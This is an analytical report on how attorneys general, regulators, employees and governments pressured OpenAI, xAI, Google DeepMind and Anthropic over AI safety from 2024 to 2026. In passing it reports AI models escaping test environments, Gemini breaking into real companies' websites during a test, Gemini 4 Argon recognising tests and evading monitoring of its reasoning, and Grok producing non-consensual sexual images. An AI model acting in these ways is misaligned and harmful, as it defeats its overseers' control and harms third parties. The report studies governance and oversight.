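A charity has no shareholders who can sue if its directors give away its property, so state attorneys general watch over it. OpenAI's non-profit is a Delaware corporation, and in Delaware the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, wherever they are incorporated. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI had also pledged that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to its purpose.

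Under charity law, the two officials could ask whether the non-profit was getting a fair price and whether its purpose would survive, but they had no authority to judge whether a particular model was safe. Since OpenAI's stated purpose was the safe development of artificial general intelligence, however, they could treat safety as part of what they had to protect.

### The December 2024 plan and the May 2025 reversal

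Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of OpenAI's planned conversion. In December OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider interests besides shareholders' returns. According to Not For Private Gain, the non-profit would become a separate philanthropic body with no explicit role in AI safety or security.

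Some critics focused on the price. The Markup (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen estimated control of OpenAI was worth at least $30 billion and wanted California to determine how much the business should pay. Others wanted the non-profit to keep control. In April 2025, twelve former employees argued in a brief filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that giving up control would violate the mission. The same month, a group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's lawyers replied in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions".

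Musk had mixed motives. He helped found OpenAI but now owns a rival, xAI. ArcaMax put his claim against OpenAI and Microsoft at more than $130 billion. In 2026 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, complained to the same two attorneys general, accusing Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg of colluding against Altman.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control after all. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Officials have an interest in taking credit, but OpenAI's announcement also cited discussions with their offices, along with advice from civic leaders. Musk's lawsuit also put pressure on OpenAI to keep the non-profit in control, so it is hard to say how much the attorneys general contributed.

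The attorneys general were in a strong position because OpenAI's restructuring was valuable and urgent to the company, and it could have lost the deal if either official had gone to court. Two months after they agreed not to object, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment in OpenAI. The external incentives model of EU enlargement predicts that conditions work best in circumstances like these.

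### What OpenAI agreed to

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October 2025, and Jennings published a similar list of commitments the next day. Only the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets, or create new shares that carry a vote on directors. In safety and security decisions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

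The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the Foundation. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over its safety and security actions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

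Kolter said in an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. In September 2024, after a 90-day review, OpenAI had announced that Kolter would chair the committee and that the committee and the full board could together delay releases, The Decoder reported. Altman had left the committee by then.

The attorneys general made the committee's powers harder to take away. OpenAI must now tell them before it materially changes the committee's authority. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes. Executives who wanted to withdraw the committee's veto would therefore face a possible lawsuit as well as resignations and bad publicity. The officials' main achievement was to preserve the non-profit's safety role, since the December 2024 plan would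 have given it no explicit one.

| | What investors wanted | What critics asked for | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | An ordinary company, possibly with board seats for investors | A non-profit that really exercises control, or full payment for giving it up | The Foundation appoints and removes the directors |
| Profits | Shares without a cap on returns | Charitable assets kept for their original purpose | No cap; about 26% of the company for the Foundation and 27% for Microsoft |
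| Safety oversight | No reported demand | Independent overseers with their own staff | A committee that can halt releases, with a chair who is not on the company's board |

Investors got nearly all the financial terms they had asked for. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, far more than Weissman's figure of $30 billion, but the two aren't directly comparable because his was a price for giving up control, which the Foundation formally kept. After the deal, Weissman called that control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

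### Where the agreement is weak

The Foundation's powers depend on a special class of shares, and its board may decide to give them up. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission for the company, or a move out of the state. Bonta's office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review such a change, but it has no veto and would have to go to court to stop it.

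The independence requirements are modest too. Apart from the chair, only one director had to serve solely on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI had a year to find that person. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

OpenAI must publish a yearly report on its progress towards its mission. Senior company staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI does not have to publish the Safety and Security Committee's decisions. The memorandum strengthens the committee's authority but contains no protection for employees who raise safety concerns.

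The memorandum requires the company to supply, free of charge, the staff and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. This gives the committee a way to get the dedicated staff it seems to lack. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so to decide against the company they would have to overrule a board they belong to.

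### The committee's record since the agreement

In 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality. His testimony that it had twice formally requested delays became public only because Musk's lawsuit went to trial. The dates of those requests are not public, so both may have come before the agreement. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems explained the decision, and CBS News did not report any role for the committee.

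OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes from test environments. The memorandum explicitly lets the committee halt releases, but one of the models involved was unreleased and the attack began during internal testing. The committee's general authority also covers development, so it could probably have demanded changes if it knew about the escapes. It is easier for outsiders to write an agreement that covers releases than one that specifies how closely engineers must watch an overnight test.

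OpenAI also remained free to reorganise the staff the committee relies on for information. The *OpenAI Report Card (2026)*, which is critical of the company, counts four safety-focused teams that OpenAI dissolved in about two years, including the Preparedness team just before the Hugging Face incident. The first, Superalignment, closed well before the agreement. OpenAI may have moved the experts rather than lost them, but the officials had no say in the reorganisations.

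OpenAI met the requirement for a second independent director on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board. The *Report Card* dismisses this as a public relations move during the uproar over Hugging Face. The uproar may well have influenced the timing and the choice of a well-known safety researcher. But OpenAI had to fill the seat anyway, and Christiano will still have a vote on the board after the uproar ends.

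Critics also noticed that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement on its tax form for 2024. The change probably matters less than it seems, because the memorandum binds the company to the mission in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI cannot change by rewording a tax form.

### What the two offices did in 2026

After October 2025 the attorneys general could no longer block the restructuring, but they could still investigate and sue. In February 2026 Bonta said his office was "beefing up" its AI expertise, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). In May EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked him to revisit the deal, citing evidence from the Musk trial.

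The offices took their most forceful known actions after the Hugging Face incident. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and then served a subpoena that also covered other cybersecurity incidents and risks, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Baker (2026) reported in November that Delaware had also served an investigative subpoena, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

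California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, blaming an "internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and created a public nuisance. He is asking a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the state was singling the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

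Bonta's two claims rest on consumer protection and nuisance law, not on breach of the memorandum, possibly because the memorandum has many provisions on who makes decisions but very few on how OpenAI must run a test. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the defendants include the Foundation itself. Any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of the charitable assets that Bonta's office also supervises.

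California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI had told Bonta's office of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of AI agents during testing. If the court counted each case once against both the company and the Foundation, the penalties would total about $400,000, a trivial sum for either. The court might count more violations than that, and any profits the defendants had to surrender could be much larger. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter most.

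OpenAI's own count of incidents is now part of the case against it. American environmental lawyers feared that companies' audits of their factories would be used against them in the same way. The Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for violations that companies report themselves, and a similar policy might keep AI companies reporting theirs.

### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Other states had no charity in their jurisdiction to supervise, so they relied on laws against deceiving consumers and on claims for injury. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. Its complaint, which has ten counts and is more than 80 pages long, names Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Attorney General James Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT aggressively while suppressing internal safety warnings (Fischer, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). Florida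 had already opened a criminal investigation into the chatbot's alleged role in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI denies any connection. Later in June, a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed the company about its treatment of users.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and presented it as safe for children. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that Arizona further alleges OpenAI let commercial priorities override its original public mission. Pusateri replied that no system is perfect, pointed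 to parental controls and other protections for young users, and offered to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

The eight states mostly want changes to the product, such as warnings, limits for minors and the deletion of children's data. They also want courts to restrict the company's research by barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). Researchers have no accepted test for that, so a judge would struggle to enforce such an order. Parental controls are much easier to check. The 2025 memorandum had already committed OpenAI to reducing risks to teenagers, but it set no standard for deciding whether the company had done enough.

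Outside demands can also get in the way of safety work. In August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote to Altman on behalf of 15 states, asking OpenAI to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that it had the tests under control. Stopping would make another escape less likely, but staff also use these tests to learn what a model could do in an attacker's hands.

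The same letter demanded that no employee face retaliation for whistleblowing, and Alabama's attorney general signed it. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reported that Alabama later subpoenaed OpenAI for the name of everyone who had ever raised a safety concern about any model test. Such a list could help investigators find the best witnesses and learn whether managers ignored them. It would also give employees a reason not to put concerns about future tests in writing.

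## Google DeepMind and xAI, two developers with wealthy owners

The attorneys general had leverage over OpenAI because investors wanted a restructuring that the two officials could obstruct. Google DeepMind and xAI have richer owners. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funds DeepMind from its search and advertising profits, and Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of the shareholder votes. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and controls it, along with the social network X, which xAI bought in March 2025.

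xAI needed outside money despite Musk's wealth. On 6 January 2026, during a scandal over sexual images that its chatbot, Grok, was producing, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion from investors including Nvidia and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. Those investors could have attached conditions or declined to invest, but there is no public sign that any did.

Google DeepMind and xAI each have a backer and leaders whom shareholders can't easily remove, so the regime model predicts that both will resist outside pressure. Their safety staffs were very different, so they are roughly comparable to the two pulp mills in Washington state.

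### How the safety staffs differed

In August 2026 Google DeepMind had an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The team assesses the risks of Google's Gemini models, including whether they could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026). Google first published a frontier safety framework in May 2024 and revised it twice in 2025.

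DeepMind also employs researchers who work on more advanced systems, and in April 2025 they published a long technical plan for keeping artificial general intelligence safe. One of them, Samuel Albanie, discussed its assumptions in an interview, *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (Filan, 2025). The plan assumes that current methods will keep producing better models, that progress will not stop at human ability, that nobody knows how fast it will go, and that abilities will grow fairly smoothly. Without the last assumption, staff could not count on testing a safeguard on a weaker model before they needed it for a stronger one.

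For most of 2025, xAI's safety team had two or three people, according to the Washington Post. The company published a draft framework in February 2025 and missed its own May deadline for finishing it. The final version, published in August, set a lenient standard for honesty. xAI would accept a model that lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when a prompt gives it a reason to lie. Grok 4, the company's main model that summer, lied 43% of the time.

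CNN reported in January 2026 that three members of this small staff, including the head of product safety, had recently left. A month later a former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at xAI. Musk answered that safety was everyone's job and dismissed separate safety departments as powerless bodies that exist to reassure outsiders. The research on decoupling found that some companies' departments do fit that description. But someone has to test a product before launch and be able to delay it, and Musk did not say who did that at xAI.

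Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), puts much more weight on having dedicated safety staff. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he called company safety teams "probably the biggest force" for making AI systems safe at a technical level. He was less keen on companies making firm safety commitments in response to public or political pressure, as DeepMind's outside critics wanted.

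### Two late model cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It considered the release experimental and planned to publish the card later. On 9 April Fortune reported that the missing card appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google published the card about a week later, and an AI governance expert told Fortune that it was "meager" and "worrisome".

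Campaigners kept complaining after the card appeared. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argues that the release broke commitments that Google and other developers, including xAI, had signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers wrote to DeepMind, asking that Google count a model as deployed once the public could use it, publish safety reports on a set timetable, and name the outside testers and the dates of their tests. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a signatory, warned of "a dangerous race" if companies treated such commitments as optional, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that Britain's AI Security Institute was among those that had tested its models.

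The lawmakers' letter came four months after Google published the card, so it can't have prompted publication. Press coverage could have, since the card came out within days of Fortune's article, though Google may have been about to publish it anyway.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, a day after an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on X. It published no system card. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results. xAI published a card on 20 August, together with its final framework.

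| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | 25 March 2025 | 9 July 2025 |
| Model card | About three weeks later | Six weeks later |
| Main critics | Journalists, campaigners, British lawmakers | Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Company's defence | The release was experimental | Its adviser said that it had run tests |

Google was twice as fast, as one would expect from a company with more people to write the card. But the two companies also faced different critics. A national magazine and then members of a legislature pressed Google, while xAI's best-known critics worked for its competitors, whom Musk had little reason to please.

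xAI did change its practice afterwards. Its cards for Grok 4 Fast, in September, and Grok 4.1, in November, have the same dates as the launches. A safety team of two or three was evidently enough to publish a card on time. This is the sort of narrow, visible fix that the regime model predicts. Changing what a popular product will do for its users requires authority over the people who run it.

### The Grok image crisis

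In late December 2025, X let users ask Grok to edit any picture posted on the site. Many told it to undress women or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly, often directly below the woman's own post. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

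Musk first responded on 3 January, after two governments had already acted. He blamed the users, saying that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India | Orders X to report within 72 hours on how it will stop the images |
| 2 January | France | Ministers refer the images to prosecutors |
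| 5 January | Britain | Ofcom, the communications regulator, demands an explanation |
| 8 January | European Union | The Commission orders X to keep all its documents about Grok |
| 9 January | **xAI** | Limits image requests on X to paying subscribers |
| 10 January | Indonesia | Blocks Grok |
| 11 January | Malaysia | Blocks Grok |
| 12 January | Britain | Ofcom opens a formal investigation of X |
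| 14 January | California | Bonta opens an investigation |
| 14 January | **xAI** | Says it has stopped Grok on X from editing real people into revealing clothing |
| 16 January | California | Bonta demands that xAI stop producing the images |
| 26 January | European Union | The Commission opens a formal investigation |
| 3 February | France | Police search X's offices in Paris |
| 3 February | Britain | The data protection regulator investigates X and xAI |

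The British government called the subscriber limit of 9 January insulting to victims, because X was now charging for the same service, and people could still make the images for free in Grok's separate app. Five days later, after Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened a case that could end in a large fine, xAI announced restrictions that also covered paying users. The order of events suggests that the blocks and investigations forced the second change, since xAI had known about the images for at least 12 days and had first tried a narrower restriction. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, with conditions.

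The fix worked only partly. Reuters reporters asked Grok to sexualise photographs of themselves and colleagues, and told it that the person in the picture had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and with 29 of 43 in a second round at the end of the month. Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X no longer produced the flood of images that had caused the outcry. xAI had therefore improved Grok most on the public account, where regulators and journalists were looking, and much less in private chats.

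Not everyone pressed for caution, either. On 12 January, two days after Indonesia blocked Grok, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the Pentagon would put it on its networks. A developer can more easily withstand a foreign ban when the American government wants its product.

xAI faced an alarmed public with a gutted safety team, so its case helps test two simple accounts of what outside pressure achieves. By February, Grok had stopped undressing people in public replies, which contradicts the view that pressure produces only paperwork when a company lacks strong safety staff. But Grok still complied with private requests, so pressure alone was not enough. xAI's lack of safety staff is one plausible reason, because somebody has to check whether a filter works in every version of a product. Another is that Musk, according to CNN's source, had been unhappy about restrictions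 on Grok's image tools. Even a large staff would have struggled to extend those restrictions against his wishes.

### What the merger with SpaceX changed

On 2 February 2026, the day before the Paris search, Musk's rocket and satellite company, SpaceX, announced that it had acquired xAI. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion.

The merger with SpaceX reduced the leverage of investors who might have objected to Grok. Before it, they owned part of an AI company and a social network. Afterwards, most of what they owned was a rocket and satellite business, and a fund that wanted to sell because of Grok would have had to give up its stake in that business as well. However, SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a listed company has to describe serious legal risks to its shareholders.

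The merger gave governments some leverage. European Union law caps fines on a large online platform at 6% of the provider's worldwide turnover, and British law at 10%. If regulators can count SpaceX's revenue, the cap becomes much higher. SpaceX also needs national licences for Starlink, its satellite internet service. In 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's Brazilian accounts to collect fines that X had not paid. X and SpaceX were separate companies at the time, and the merger makes such a step easier to justify in court.

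The effect is less clear for the United States. NASA and the Pentagon are among SpaceX's largest customers, so they could in theory demand changes to Grok. But they depend on SpaceX to launch astronauts and satellites, and few rivals could replace it, which leaves them little leverage.

### Google DeepMind in 2026

Google's safety staff and other employees lost a major argument in April 2026. Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The contract rules out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but it also bars Google from vetoing lawful operational decisions. Google described the agreement as an amendment to an existing contract. According to thezvi's *AI #166*, Google also agreed to change or remove safety barriers on request, and was under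 no deadline or pressure to do so.

About 600 employees from DeepMind, Google's cloud business and other divisions had signed a letter against such work, warning of "irreparable damage" to the company's reputation. *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, by the research scientist Alex Turner, describes how he lobbied Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and then sent DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a 25-page proposal that nobody evaluated. Google signed the contract, and Turner resigned. Dean, who had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, later left too, though *Why I Left Google DeepMind* notes that nothing public connects his departure with the contract.

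Wiblin, who criticised Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic by name in late 2026, thinks such objections work partly because companies fear losing staff who decide their employer is "the bad guys". Google did not seem very worried about this. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reported that some employees were worn out by what one called a "constant battle" over the Pentagon deal, while others blamed low morale on a sense of being a step behind competitors. Google told reporters that fewer AI staff were leaving than a year earlier and that more than 90% of people offered AI jobs accepted (The Next Web, 2026). If those figures are right, the resignations did the company little harm.

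In July Hassabis called for an American watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Three weeks later he changed roles, and DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over the division (Deccan Chronicle, *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role*, 2026). The background was commercial trouble, which *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) traces to late models and exhausted staff.

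Google then moved the 90-person responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs, which handles its lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES reported that some employees feared the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models. Crilly and colleagues give this worry some support, since they found that companies faking social responsibility kept such units in similar departments. On the other hand, the team no longer reports to the managers who have to get Gemini out on time. The move would be easier to judge if Google said whether the team can still delay a launch.

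#### The break-ins Google did not report

In May 2026 the evaluator Irregular ran a cyberattack exercise in which Gemini got into the websites of three real companies after finding public information online and guessing the login details. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July that their models had breached real systems during its tests. The four companies disclosed the breaches separately, with Google last, in September.

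Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) reports that Google spoke about the incident only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that Gemini had mistaken the sites for part of the test and had stopped in all three cases. "In this case, the model acted appropriately," she said. Google had seen no need to publish the incident because it did not consider it misalignment.

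The distinction has some merit, because a model that stops when it notices a mistake is less worrying than one that carries on. But the three companies still had intrusions on their websites, and outsiders needed the details to judge whether Gemini had stopped for the reason Google gave. Google had used a similar argument in 2025, when it held back the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card because the release was "experimental", and both times its own classification determined what the public learned.

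#### Gemini 4

Google documented its next major model much better. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and released it to paying subscribers on 13 October, according to *Google ra mắt Gemini 4 Carbon*. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on the day of release, sets out Google's approach to the model's safety. The full *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers outside testing, which the British lawmakers had asked about, and whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

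thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, welcomed the report's 217 pages and then criticised what was in them. Google compared Argon sometimes with one older model and sometimes with another, so that Argon always came out ahead, and it gave many scores without enough context to interpret them. Argon was also much better than its predecessors at noticing when it was being tested, which makes good results harder to trust. Its written reasoning is readable by default, and staff can monitor it for signs of bad intent, but Argon could often evade this monitoring when it had a reason to. Evasion made it worse at hard tasks, which is some comfort.

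Google released Argon's successor, Carbon, first to approved cybersecurity specialists and then, in November, to its top-tier subscribers. Google reports that serious warnings of misaligned behaviour during internal coding work fell by almost 80%, though that figure depends on how much its own monitors detect.

### Whether the safety staff made the difference

Google's stronger staff probably made its written responses more thorough, since two or three people could not have run the tests behind a 217-page report. There is only weak evidence that the staff also made Google respond faster, mainly a three-week gap between two late model cards, and the break-ins suggest the opposite.

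Staff had less influence over decisions about money or reputation. Google signed the Pentagon contract over the objections of hundreds of employees, and it did not disclose the break-ins even though it employed many people who understood why they mattered.

Several other differences could explain why Google never had a scandal like Grok's. Grok was attached to a social network, so it posted each image publicly, where the victim could see it. WIRED reported in December 2025 that people were also using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to edit photos of women to show them in bikinis, but those images stayed private unless the user shared them. The same weakness did less damage there and drew attention from fewer regulators.

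Google also has more to lose. It sells advertising and cloud services to large companies that dislike scandal, and its lawyers have long experience with European regulators. As in the factories Delmas and Toffel studied, the lawyers may have made managers more responsive to officials. They may also have made Google slower to admit the break-ins.

Musk's and Brin's opinions of content filters differ less than their reputations do, so they may not explain much of the difference between the two companies. Musk has long treated filters as censorship, and Brin complained in a 2025 memo to staff that Google was building "nanny products" full of them. At Google, an owner's complaint has to pass through several layers of managers and lawyers before it affects a product, while Musk could give orders directly to xAI's engineers.

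xAI also has the weaker model. In November 2026, its Grok 4.7 scored 34 on an index of AI ability and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*. A weaker model is less likely to give real help to someone building a weapon, which may justify some of the difference in testing. The gap in ability does not excuse the image scandal, because making those images took only an ordinary picture editor.

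Google's record suggests that visibility mattered as well as staff. In February 2024 Gemini produced historically absurd pictures, such as black soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms, which users immediately posted online. Within days Google stopped Gemini from making images of people, and it did not restore the feature for about six months. The missing Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, whose absence journalists and specialists noticed, took about three weeks to appear. The break-ins, which at first only Google and its contractor knew about, became public about seven weeks after Irregular's warning. Switching off a feature and publishing a report are different kinds of response, so the comparison is loose, but Google had a large safety staff in all three cases and moved fastest when outsiders could see the problem.

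## Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon and its revised safety policy

Two months before Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful purpose, Anthropic refused similar terms and the government punished it. The government wanted Anthropic to remove safeguards, whereas most of the outsiders who pressed OpenAI and xAI wanted more of them. In the same week, Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop training models that it could not make safe, citing competition from other developers as a reason.

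### Anthropic's defences

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 and presented it as the more careful company. It employs many safety researchers, and in September 2023 it published the first frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic also set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect its mission from its investors. As the company described it in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and gradually gain the power to choose a majority of its directors. They influence the release of a model only through the directors they choose. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Unlike OpenAI's board in 2023, the Trust has never publicly fought the company's leaders, so it is unclear whether its power would survive such a conflict.

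### Two uses that Anthropic refused

The fullest record of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out mostly undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do or switch it off.

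In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Amodei argued that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons when a mistake could kill people. He said he was basing the limits on how the models behave, not second-guessing the military's expertise. He also offered repeatedly to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

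### The deadline and the ban

In January 2026 Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". Then he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the military, to obtain Claude without Anthropic's limits on its use. Lin later noted that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

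Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon, before the deadline passed, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing up to six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The label normally applies to firms tied to foreign adversaries. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

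OpenAI had announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. Amodei told his staff in a leaked memo that the deal's safety measures were "safety theater". Altman told OpenAI's board that the move looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Conversation. In that article, the philosopher Michael Gregory compares the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each drops its safeguards for fear that a rival will do so first. Gregory adds that this differs from ordinary competition because the government itself creates the incentive.

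### The government's argument

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, conceded in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may decline the government's business. But he objected to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what the technology will do for them. Michael made a similar point on television in November. He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, although many of the Pentagon's suppliers make weapons, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The two limits Lin describes are much narrower.

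The Pentagon also accused Anthropic of wanting to approve operations. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had offered to make exceptions to their limits if the Pentagon called them in real time to ask. An officer has good reason not to want to call a supplier during an operation. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

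Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can easily replace the head of a software company, which is a serious argument against letting Amodei decide what counts as acceptable surveillance. If the law is out of date, as he says, Congress should update it. The argument is weaker for autonomous weapons, because Anthropic objected partly on the grounds that its product would fail, and a company that tests a product is well placed to judge that. At most, these points justify the Pentagon buying from another company. Lin accepted that it could do so, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch. Hegseth's order went much further. It would have barred a company that makes army boots, for example, from using Claude to do its accounts.

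### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C. on 9 March. The two courts considered different designations under different laws.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
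| Does Anthropic qualify? | No, it openly enforced limits in a contract | Yes, it trains restrictions into Claude |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
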